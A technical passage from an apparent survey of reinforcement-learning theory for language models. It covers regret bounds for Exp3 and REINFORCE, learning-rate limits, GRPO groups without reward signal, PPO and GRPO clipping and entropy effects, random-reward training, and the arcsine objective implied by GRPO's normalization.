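The division also affects the regret bound. Hoeffding's lemma, which limited $\log Z_t$ in the proof for Hedge, needs rewards in a fixed range, and an estimated loss can be as large as $1/\pi_t(y)$. For losses that are never negative, another inequality can take its place:

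$$\log Z_t \le -\eta\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\hat\ell_t(y) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_y \pi_t(y)\,\hat\ell_t(y)^2$$

The squared estimate contains $1/\pi_t(y)^2$. One factor of $\pi_t(y)$ in the sum and another from the chance of drawing $y$ cancel it, so the last sum averages to $\sum_y \ell_t(y)^2$. This is at most $N$, the number of possible responses. The rest of the proof is the same as for Hedge and gives

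$$R_T \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\star\|\pi_1)}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N T}{2}$$

If the policy starts uniform over the responses, the best learning rate $\eta$ gives a regret bound of $\sqrt{2NT\log N}$. With $N = 100$ responses and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, the bound is 3,035, compared with 152 for Hedge with full feedback.

A good base model reduces the divergence in the first term but not the $N$ in the second. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are $10^{50}$ texts of ten tokens, so even for responses this short, the bound exceeds the worst possible regret until $T$ is larger than $10^{50}$. No other algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, because if one text chosen at random earns 1 and all others earn 0, a learner finds it within $T$ draws with probability at most $T/N$.

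The division is also impractical because long responses have tiny probabilities. If a model writes a response of 1,000 tokens and gives each token a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-97}$, so Exp3 would multiply the response's loss by about $10^{97}$.

Because of the softmax, REINFORCE doesn't have to weight rewards by the inverse probability of the sampled response. One can estimate the gradient of expected reward by dividing the sampled response's reward by its probability $\pi_\theta(y)$ and multiplying by $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$. Under a softmax, $\nabla\pi_\theta(y)$ contains a factor of $\pi_\theta(y)$, which cancels the division. NeuRD skips the softmax derivative, so its estimate still divides by the probability, as Morrill, Bowling and colleagues explain in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2022).

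Suppose a response with probability 0.001 earns 1 and everything else earns 0. The table compares what happens to its logit under REINFORCE and under Hedge with rewards divided by probabilities:

| | Rise when drawn | Average rise per round | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $0.999\,\eta$ | $0.001\,\eta$ | $0.03\,\eta$ |
| Hedge with division | $1{,}000\,\eta$ | $\eta$ | $32\,\eta$ |

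In both rows the standard deviation is about 32 times the average rise, so REINFORCE is no less noisy relative to its progress. It moves a thousand times less, as the exact plain gradient does, so sampling doesn't restore the adversarial guarantee.

### Between Exp3 and REINFORCE

Morrill and colleagues propose a rule with a dial between the two. It divides the reward not by $\pi_t(y)$ but by

$$\min\{1,\; \pi_t(y) + \gamma\}$$

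where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ the rule is NeuRD with sampled feedback, which for a table of logits is Exp3. With $\gamma = 1$ the divisor is always 1, and the rule differs from REINFORCE only in how it changes the logits of responses that the learner did not draw. For a response with probability 0.001, the settings in between look like this:

| $\gamma$ | Weight when drawn | Share of the true reward kept on average |
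|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

A larger $\gamma$ gives less noise and more bias. Rewards in this method are zero or negative, so shrinking them toward zero makes a rare response look better than it is and makes the learner more likely to try it again.

Morrill and colleagues prove that one can feed these estimates to any full-feedback algorithm. If payoffs lie between −1 and 0, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret exceeds the algorithm's regret on the estimated payoffs by at most

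$$N\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_t + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\gamma_{\min}} + 1\right)\log\frac{N+1}{\delta}$$

The first term bounds the regret due to bias, and the second bounds the regret due to noise. Letting $\gamma_t$ shrink like $1/\sqrt{Nt}$ keeps both at order $\sqrt{NT}$, apart from the logarithm. With $\gamma = 1$ in every round, the first term is $NT$, which exceeds the worst possible regret. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound for Exp3 but not for REINFORCE.

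Their experiments favour the REINFORCE end. They trained small neural networks for 300,000 steps on two control tasks, catching a falling ball and balancing a pole on a cart. On the first task, the method was clearly less reliable with $\gamma = 0$ and nearly matched the softmax policy gradient with $\gamma = 1$. On the second, it did substantially worse than the softmax policy gradient, and $\gamma$ made little difference. They tuned the learning rate for the softmax policy gradient, which gave it an advantage. More importantly, the rules of both tasks stay fixed, so the experiments measure how much the noise hurts performance but don't test whether the adversarial guarantee makes up for it.

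### Learning rates for a fixed reward

REINFORCE does have guarantees when the reward distribution is fixed. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with REINFORCE*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2020) proved a sublinear regret bound for updates based on a single sampled trajectory or a batch of fixed size, whereas earlier results needed exact gradients or ever larger batches. Their version of REINFORCE adds a penalty that keeps every action's probability away from zero, and the bound applies to problems small enough to write as a table. More recent work drops the penalty and studies how large the learning rate can be.

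In the standard setting, there are $N$ responses with fixed average rewards, the policy starts uniform, and the learner updates after every sampled response. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in average reward between the best and second-best responses.

For two responses, Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, find that regret grows logarithmically when the learning rate $\eta$ is below a sharp threshold proportional to $\Delta$. Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, gives an explicit bound for a continuous-time version of the algorithm. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, that bound is 116 after a million rounds. Nobody knows $\Delta$ before training, so Baudry and colleagues conclude that one has to estimate it to be sure of logarithmic regret with a constant learning rate.

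Baudry and colleagues show that the learning rate must also shrink in proportion to $1/N$ as the number of responses $N$ grows. If it exceeds $3\log 3/(N-1)$, there is a problem on which regret eventually grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, even though the gap is at least 1/2.

Lattimore's theorem for discrete rounds, mentioned earlier for its squared logarithm, has the following exact form. Here $\Delta_{\max}$ is the gap between the best response and the worst:

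$$\eta \le \frac{\Delta^2}{120\,\Delta_{\max}\log(NT)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R_T = O\!\left(\frac{N\log N\,\log T}{\eta}\right)$$

A simplified version of the proof shows where the terms come from. The logits sum to zero, because each update raises one by as much as it lowers the others combined. With high probability none of them falls below about $-\log T$, since the updates to a response become negligible once it is very improbable. So the best response's logit can't rise above about $N\log T$. Each round raises that logit on average by $\eta$ times the best response's probability times the current shortfall. If that probability never falls much below $1/N$, the shortfalls can sum to at most about $N^2\log T/\eta$. Lattimore improves $N^2$ to $N\log N$ by using the fact that the best response becomes more probable as its logit rises. The learning rate is kept small so that the best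 response's probability doesn't fall too far early on.

The condition severely restricts $\eta$. With ten responses, $\Delta = 0.1$, $\Delta_{\max} = 1$ and a million rounds, $\eta$ can be at most 0.000005. Even if the hidden constant is only 1, the regret bound is then about 60 million, while the worst possible regret is one million. The bound drops below the worst possible regret only after roughly a hundred million rounds.

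### How noise picks a winner

Part of this severity is unavoidable. Let $\pi_t(1)$ be the probability of the best response and $\pi_t(a)$ that of a rival with gap $\Delta_a$, and let $\rho_t$ be the policy's current shortfall in expected reward. On average, one update changes the best response's lead over the rival, measured in logits, by

$$\eta\,\Big[\pi_t(a)\,\Delta_a + \big(\pi_t(1)-\pi_t(a)\big)\,\rho_t\Big]$$

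The term with $\Delta_a$ always favours the best response. The term with $\rho_t$ favours whichever of the best response and the runner-up is currently more probable, and it is large as long as the policy still puts much probability on bad responses. The coverage collapse in the previous section happened because the base model already gave the runner-up a higher probability than the best response. This doesn't happen with exact gradients and a uniform start, because the best response is never less probable than the runner-up. With sampling, a few lucky draws can make the runner-up more probable.

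Lattimore builds an example in which they do. The best response earns 1 on average, the runner-up earns $1-\Delta$, and a number of others, proportional to $\log(T/\Delta)$, earn 0. While training suppresses the bad responses, the lead grows exponentially from two sources. One is the real difference in reward, which contributes an amount proportional to $2\Delta$. The other is random and has a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt\eta$, with the same growing factor. The sign of the lead therefore depends on the ratio $2\Delta/\sqrt\eta$. In this approximation, which holds while the lead is small, the chance that the runner-up gets ahead is as follows:

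| Learning rate | Chance that the runner-up leads |
|---|---|
| $\Delta^2/4$ | 0.003% |
| $\Delta^2$ | 2% |
| $4\Delta^2$ | 16% |
| $100\Delta^2$ | 42% |

By the time the bad responses have negligible probability, one of the two good ones has nearly all of it. If that one is the runner-up, the probability of the best response may be below $1/T$, and there is at least a one-half chance that it stays below 1/2 for the rest of the run. Lattimore proves that regret on this example is at least proportional to $\Delta T$ once $\eta$ exceeds a constant times $\Delta^2$. The proof is for continuous time, but simulations of the ordinary algorithm with $\Delta = 0.002$ show the same behaviour. Similar simulations with only three responses suggest that the effect requires many bad responses.

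Most of the danger is at the start. Lattimore suggests raising the learning rate once the best response has a secure lead, but the learner can't tell when that happens because it doesn't know which response is best.

### Convergence at any learning rate

These results seem to conflict with *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which proves that the policy converges to the best response with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, however large. The theorem assumes that no two responses have the same average reward.

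The reason is the factor $1-\pi_t(y)$ in the REINFORCE update. As a response approaches probability 1, each further success raises its logit by less. Even if the learner drew the same response forever, the total probability of all the others would shrink no faster than about $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ over all rounds is infinite, so the learner is certain to draw a different response eventually. The rest of the proof shows that it can't keep exploring only suboptimal responses.

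Natural gradient steps don't have this protection. Suppose two responses always earn 1 and 0.5 and start with equal probabilities, $\eta$ is 1, and the learner divides each reward by the response's probability. Each time the learner draws the worse response, that response's logit rises by at least 0.5 relative to the other's, so the better response's probability shrinks exponentially over a run of such draws. Multiplying the probabilities of these draws gives a 24% chance that the learner never draws the better response. Writing the same rule with losses, as Exp3 does, avoids this problem here because drawing the worse response then lowers its logit.

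The two results about REINFORCE are compatible because the convergence theorem fixes the problem and lets $T$ go to infinity, whereas Lattimore fixes $T$ and then chooses a problem that is hard for that many rounds. A much longer run on that problem would recover. For any fixed problem without ties, the average shortfall goes to zero at every constant learning rate, so REINFORCE on a table of logits is no-regret on that reward distribution. But at a given learning rate, no single rate of convergence holds for all problems.

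An earlier paper, *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), gives a bound for small $\eta$. The expected shortfall after $t$ rounds is at most $C/t$, where $C$ depends on the individual problem and is proportional to $1/\mathbb{E}[c^2]$, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the best response has during the run. If $c$ were 1/150 in every run, the level reached in the example of coverage collapse, the factor $1/\mathbb{E}[c^2]$ would be 22,500. Baudry and colleagues later found a small error in the proof, and Lattimore expects that the corrected regret bound would contain a power of $\log T$.

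Jia and Ouyang's *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (July 2026) proves logarithmic regret for much larger learning rates, up to $\Delta/(2N)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the example with ten responses, this allows an $\eta$ of 0.005, a thousand times Lattimore's limit. However, the bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with $N$ and is about $7\times10^{14}$ in the same example. The result doesn't contradict Lattimore's lower bound, because with as many responses as that example has, the constant is larger than $T$.

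Jia and Ouyang also prove convergence at any constant learning rate in continuous time, but they warn that this does not imply logarithmic expected regret. For example, if one run in a thousand stays on the wrong response for a million rounds, those runs add $1{,}000\Delta$ to the expected regret, even if every run eventually converges.

### Groups without signal

All these bounds increase with the number of possible responses, which is so large for language models that the bounds give no useful numbers. The important quantity for language models is how often the model draws a correct response, and its effect is easy to calculate for GRPO.

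Because GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline, every advantage is zero if all responses in a group earn the same reward. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that the group then contributes nothing to the gradient except through a KL penalty, if there is one. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the group has 16 responses. The chance that it contains both successes and failures is $1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$:

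| Pass rate $p$ | Groups with any signal |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.5 | more than 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 0.99 | 15% |

At a pass rate of 0.001, it takes about 63 groups on average to see one success. A typical question in the R1-Zero run came up only once or twice, so a question this hard had a 2% or 3% chance of providing any direct signal.

A group without signal doesn't bias the gradient. The exact gradient for a hard problem is also tiny, because of the factor $\pi_t(y)$. Sampled gradients have the same small average, but most are zero and a few are large. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), which analyses GRPO without clipping, finds that the gradient is largest at a pass rate of one half, where the variance of a 0-or-1 reward, $p(1-p)$, is highest. At a pass rate of 0.001, the variance is 250 times smaller.

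The missing gradient at both ends of the table matters for regret only when the model always fails a problem. The shortfall is then as large as possible, and it keeps adding to regret for as long as there is no signal. When the model always solves a problem, there is no shortfall, so the missing gradient only wastes computing time.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this behaviour as a natural curriculum, since training concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. That description is fair when there are many problems of intermediate difficulty, but they become scarcer during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, warns that the range of useful prompts shrinks as the model improves, and that training can stop as a result while the usual metrics look fine. It recommends logging the share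 of groups without signal from the first step. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines essentially the complement of this share, the fraction of prompts whose groups have some variation in reward.

### Low reward variance

The problem is older than GRPO's popularity. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that for a prompt $x$ the gradient of expected reward satisfies

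$$\|\nabla J_x(\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,G_x\,\sigma_x^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response, $G_x$ is the greatest sensitivity of the logits to the weights, and $\sigma_x$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own responses. They show that the expected PPO gradient vanishes in the same way. The theorem concerns exact gradients, so drawing more responses reduces the noise but does not make the gradient larger.

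The theorem's bound is loose. When the pass rate falls from 0.5 to 0.001, $\sigma_x^{2/3}$ falls only from 0.63 to 0.1. For a tabular policy with one correct and one wrong response, the same drop in pass rate would shrink the gradient by a factor of 250. The theorem is useful because it covers neural networks and rewards of any shape.

Their experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, small models even at the time, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. One of these was NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage; the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering. PPO changed the rewards for prompts with little variation much less than for others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial standard deviation of reward and its change in average reward was 0.48 for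 PPO, compared with 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning on reference answers.

Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for varied output did not solve the problem. The Adam optimizer did not solve it either, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch and so leaves the gradients from flat prompts just as small relative to the rest. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning did help. On some datasets, after supervised training on only 1% of the prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. So little training can be enough because even a low pass rate gives many groups a signal. If supervised examples raise the pass rate from 0.001 to 0.05, the share of 16-response groups with a signal rises from 1.6% to 56%.

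Later methods mostly work on the groups themselves. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several of them:

- DAPO detects groups with identical rewards and replaces them by sampling again.
- GRESO predicts from a prompt's history that its next group will carry no signal, and skips it.
- RL-ZVP gives the tokens in such a group nonzero advantages based on how uncertain the model was when it wrote them.

DAPO and GRESO save computing time, but they don't make success on a hard problem more likely. At a pass rate of 0.001, the learner still has to draw about a thousand responses to find a correct one. RL-ZVP produces a gradient even when every attempt at a hard problem has failed, but it relies on the model's uncertainty, which doesn't indicate what a correct answer would have been. According to *EP-GRPO*, finding a principled signal for groups with identical rewards without outside computation is an open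 problem.

Changing rewards make groups without signal more harmful, because a problem the model almost always solves can become one it almost always fails. Suppose the model gives response A with probability 0.999999, and the reward then changes so that only response B earns anything. Nearly every group now consists of 16 failures, which leave the policy unchanged under GRPO. If B has the remaining probability of one in a million, it first appears after about 62,500 groups on average. Replacing the group average with a constant baseline hardly helps, because each failure then lowers A's logit only by an amount proportional to $1-\pi_t(\mathrm{A})$, which is one millionth.

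## What do clipping and normalization in PPO and GRPO change?

Clipping and normalization do not make the policy gradient no-regret. Clipping switches off part of the gradient once the policy has moved away from the one that generated its training samples. This makes it safer to reuse samples, but it does not help the policy recover responses that have become rare. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does help with that, but it also replaces expected reward with a different objective, so a model can do well on that objective and still have linear regret on the reward its developers intended.

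### The clipped objective

Because PPO and GRPO take several gradient steps on each batch, all steps but the first use samples from an outdated policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. To correct for this, both methods multiply each sample's advantage $A(y)$ by the ratio $w(y) = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$. They then clip the ratio:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\min\big\{w(y)\,A(y),\;\operatorname{clip}(w(y),\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A(y)\big\}\Big]$$

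The clip function moves any ratio outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. $c$ is usually 0.2, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. For language models, most implementations apply the formula to each token separately. In GRPO, every token in a response is given that response's advantage.

Because of the minimum, clipping acts on only one side of the interval for each sign of the advantage:

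| | Ratio below $1-c$ | Ratio inside | Ratio above $1+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | full gradient | full gradient | no gradient |
| Negative advantage | no gradient | full gradient | full gradient |

Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, condense this into one condition. A sample keeps its gradient if $A>0$ and $w\le 1+c$, or if $A<0$ and $w\ge 1-c$. For example, when $c=0.2$, a good response ($A>0$) with a ratio of 1.5 contributes $1.2A$ to the objective. A small change to the policy doesn't change that value, so the gradient is zero. If the ratio has fallen to 0.5, the response contributes $0.5A$ and the gradient still pushes its probability back up.

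The ends of the clipping interval affect the gradient only by determining which ratios are out of range. In *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that replacing an out-of-range ratio with 1 gives exactly the same gradient as replacing it with the nearest end.

If developers use each batch for a single update, every ratio equals 1 when they compute the gradient, so clipping has no effect. PPO is then the plain policy gradient with a baseline.

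### Ratios outside the interval

The policy can move further than PPO's clipping interval suggests, although many descriptions treat the interval as a limit on its movement. A single large step can raise a ratio from 1 to 1.5, and clipping then removes the gradient without pulling the ratio back. Updates on other samples also move the ratio, because probabilities must sum to 1 and because a neural network shares its weights between responses. Unsampled responses don't appear in the objective. If the probability of a common response falls from 0.99 to 0.98, its ratio is about 0.99, well inside the interval, but the total probability of all other responses doubles from 0.01 to 0.02.

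A small example shows how loose the limit is. Suppose that under $\pi_{\text{old}}$ a correct response with reward 1 has probability 0.01, and a wrong response with reward 0 has probability 0.99. Their advantages are 0.99 and −0.01. The gradient from the correct response stops when its probability passes 0.012. The gradient from the wrong response continues until its ratio falls to 0.8, and by then the correct response has probability 0.208. Clipping removes 99% of the gradient at 0.012, but the remaining 1% can still raise the correct response's probability to about 21 times its starting value, given enough steps on the same batch.

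Clipping each token's ratio limits the ratio of a complete response even less, because token ratios multiply. If every token's ratio were at most 1.2, the ratio of a ten-token response could still reach about 6.2, and that of a 1,000-token response could reach about $10^{79}$.

### A speed limit would not cause linear regret

If clipping did enforce its interval, no response's probability could grow by more than 20% per round. A response with a probability of $10^{-6}$ would then need at least 72 rounds to reach one half, because $1.2^{72}$ is just over 500,000.

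Limiting how much a probability can change per step does not by itself cause linear regret, because Hedge already has a similar limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, a Hedge step multiplies each probability by a factor between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^\eta$, so with $\eta = \log 1.2 \approx 0.18$ the factor stays between 0.8 and 1.2. If one response always earns 1 and the others earn 0, Hedge takes 76 rounds to raise that response's probability from $10^{-6}$ to one half, but its regret bound still holds. In the earlier example with 10,000 rounds, the best $\eta$ was 0.06, which lets a probability grow by only about 6% per round.

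The plain gradient has linear regret because the factor $\pi_t(y)$ keeps changes to the probabilities of rare responses small, far below any clipping limit. Clipping only restricts large changes, so it can't speed up these small ones. In matching pennies with the forfeit option, a PPO learner that makes one exact update per round makes the same updates as the plain gradient, so its regret is also linear.

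### What theory says clipping does

*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats PPO as a policy gradient method that reuses its samples. In each cycle, the first step follows the true gradient. Later steps follow a surrogate, whose error is at most a constant times the distance between the current weights and the weights that generated the data.

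When a whole response is treated as one option, weighting by the ratio is exact, so clipping is the only source of the error. Applying PPO token by token adds two more sources, because it ignores the ratios of the other tokens and evaluates each token by how the old policy would have continued.

Döring and colleagues first analyse exact gradients. Let there be $M$ cycles of $K$ steps each, let $\Delta_0$ be the initial shortfall from the best achievable reward, and let $B$ collect the constants that govern the surrogate's error. For a small enough learning rate $\eta$, at least one of the policies along the way satisfies

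$$\|\nabla J\|^2 \le \frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta M K} + \frac{\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1)\,B^2}{6}$$

Taking more steps per generation batch makes the first term smaller and the second larger. R1-Zero's training used 16 steps, which divides the first term by 16 relative to one step per batch and raises the second from zero to $77.5\,\eta^2B^2$. Reusing samples therefore helps when the learning rate is small, which matches the practice of taking many small steps on samples that take a lot of compute to generate.

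The theorem guarantees a small gradient, which is weaker than a small shortfall. If the only rewarded response has a probability of $10^{-6}$, a tabular softmax policy has a gradient of about $1.4\times10^{-6}$ but still misses nearly all the available reward. According to Döring and colleagues, two other recent convergence proofs do not cover the reuse of reshuffled data, and one of them assumes that probabilities stay bounded away from zero. That assumption excludes the case where the plain gradient works worst. All of these results are for a fixed reward.

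Huang and colleagues separate the role of clipping from that of the KL penalty by comparing two stylized versions of PPO, both of which reset the reference every round. PPO-NoClip has only the KL penalty, and PPO-Lite adds clipping.

The KL penalty gives each round a target policy, the Hedge update, which clipping alone doesn't provide. In the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, the clipped objective without a penalty is flat once the probability of the correct response exceeds 0.208, so a policy that gives it 0.21 scores the same as one that gives it 1. Huang and colleagues choose the narrowest clipping interval that is guaranteed to leave the Hedge update unclipped. For rewards between −1 and 1, this interval runs from $e^{-2\eta}$ to $e^{2\eta}$. Their choice of $\eta = 1$ gives an interval from 0.14 to 7.4, while the usual upper end of 1.2 corresponds to $\eta \approx 0.09$.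 A stronger penalty means a smaller $\eta$, and therefore calls for tighter clipping.

In this analysis, clipping protects against noise. Suppose a response had probability 0.001 when the batch was drawn, and the policy we want to evaluate gives it 0.5. Its ratio is 500, so in a batch of 1,000 samples, each copy adds 0.5 to the estimated reward if the true reward is 1. But 37% of such batches contain no copy and 26% contain two or more, so the estimate is often 0 or at least 1. With clipping at 7.4, each copy adds only 0.0074, so a few copies can no longer dominate the estimate.

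For policies that are a softmax over fixed features, a strong KL penalty already keeps the ratios small, and adding clipping doesn't improve the guarantee. For more general policies, clipping lets Huang and colleagues bound the number of samples needed without assuming anything about the ratios. The bound is proportional to the base model's coverage $\mathcal{C}$ and inversely proportional to the cube of the target shortfall. It assumes that the optimizer nearly solves the clipped problem in every round. They leave open how to solve it, since the objective isn't differentiable at the ends of the clipping interval.

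### Rare tokens and entropy

A fixed ratio interval lets a rare token's probability change much less in absolute terms than a common token's. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares a token with probability 0.8, which can rise to 0.96 before clipping acts, with one at 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012. The paper treats these values as hard limits, but they are only the points at which the gradient stops. It estimates that the common token's change contributes 0.016 to the KL divergence and the rare token's 0.0002. It proposes an interval whose width is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\pi_{\text{old}}}$, and so is wider for rare tokens. With the paper's example settings, the rare token can reach 0.024 and the common one about 0.92.

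The most common remedy is simply to raise the upper end of the interval. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises it from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower end at 0.8. The rare token's probability can then reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012, which is a tiny difference for a single update but could matter more over many. If a probability grew as fast as permitted, it would go from $10^{-6}$ to one half in 54 rounds instead of 72. In an experiment in *Learning on the Job* (2025), which trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on programming problems, raising the upper end to 1.28 stopped a steady fall in entropy and greatly improved test accuracy. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, and it is zero when the policy always makes the same choice.

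Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why upper and lower clipping have opposite effects on entropy. At most positions in a text, one token has nearly all the probability. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. A token with a probability above 0.83 can't become 20% more likely, so upper clipping acts only on less likely tokens. It removes some of the updates that would make them more likely, which lowers entropy. Lower clipping also acts mostly on unlikely tokens, but it removes updates that would make them even less likely, which raises entropy.

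Their proofs cover only a single small step of a tabular policy, so they also tested the claim on a real network with the AdamW optimizer. They copied a model after its first update and varied only the clipping in the second update. Upper clipping lowered entropy by about 0.0015, and lower clipping raised it by about 0.0006. Clipping had no such effect when they trained a randomly initialized network, which starts with nearly uniform token probabilities.

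They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with true rewards, three times for each setting, and tested it on four benchmarks:

| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| Upper end only | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| Lower end only | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Without upper clipping, the model had better coverage, meaning it solved more problems at least once, but its average accuracy, and so its expected reward, hardly changed. Better coverage does not reduce regret while the reward stays fixed and the model keeps its accuracy, but it gives the model more alternatives to switch to if the reward changes. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points in the first column.

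Widening the interval for every token also lets the probabilities of common tokens increase further. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, found that rewarding tokens with a probability above 0.7 lowers entropy, while rewarding tokens with a probability below 0.3 raises it. Penalizing these tokens has the opposite effects. They therefore raise the upper threshold for rare tokens, lower it for common ones, and change the thresholds during training.

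### Training on random rewards

Training with random rewards shows what the update rule does when there is nothing to learn. If a coin flip decides each reward, every policy has the same expected reward. Yet Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that such training made some Qwen models much better at mathematics. They suspected that clipping was responsible, because it favours responses that already have high probability under the model.

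Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) tested this by switching clipping off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with coin-flip rewards, 16 responses per prompt, a clipping interval from 0.8 to 1.2 and no KL penalty. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it, so clipping can't explain the gains. They also calculated that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction.

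Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Clipping also kept training stable. Without clipping, a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded around step 150 and its accuracy dropped sharply.

The gains probably depend on what the model can already do. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that random rewards do less damage to a model whose responses are mostly correct. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that this can't be the whole explanation. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same responses with the same random rewards. Over 16 runs, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, the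 earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points and the later one gained 13.7. The problems were synthetic arithmetic, so leaked test answers are unlikely to have caused the gains.

Accuracy rose in these experiments even though the reward contained no information, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that the algorithm is following its reward. The loss of entropy is more relevant to regret. A stretch of uninformative rewards can make rare tokens rarer, and the plain gradient then takes longer to recover them if a later reward favours them.

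### What GRPO's normalization maximizes

GRPO computes advantages from a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward is almost harmless. Because that mean includes the response's own reward, subtracting it multiplies the expected gradient by $1-1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. For groups of 16, this shrinks it by about 6% without changing its direction.

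Dividing by the standard deviation changes more. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the pass rate is $p$. In a very large group, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *SPPO* (2026) shows that a success then has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At a pass rate of 0.9, these are 0.33 and −3, so each failure counts nine times as much as each success.

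To find the objective, recall that the average of $(r-p)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the model's responses is the gradient of the pass rate, $\nabla p$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives this derivation. So GRPO climbs the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over prompts, not the average of $p$.

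*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that other methods fit the same pattern. Plain REINFORCE maximizes $p$ itself, while rejection sampling, which trains only on correct responses, roughly maximizes $\log p$. The slope of each objective gives the weight of a small improvement in the pass rate:

| Pass rate | REINFORCE | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
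| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

GRPO gives extra weight to both very hard and very easy prompts, though in practice small groups limit this weight. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact step for a group of $G$ responses, $k$ of them correct. The step equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the average gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ over correct responses minus the average over incorrect ones. With one correct response in 16, that response has an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx 3.9$, the largest possible in a group of that size.

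Dr. GRPO, another variant, omits the division, which restores the ordinary objective, $p$, and makes the steps smaller. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when one response in the group is correct, omitting the division shrinks advantages nearly threefold for groups of 8 and up to about tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. Huang, Liu and Chen keep the division but clip the product of ratio and advantage so that very hard and very easy prompts can't produce extreme updates. Their method beat GRPO's best accuracy by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

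The choice of prompts changes the objective too. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) proves that uniform sampling gives the arcsine objective and that sampling by pass rate gives different objectives. Discarding groups without signal after sampling only rescales the objective.

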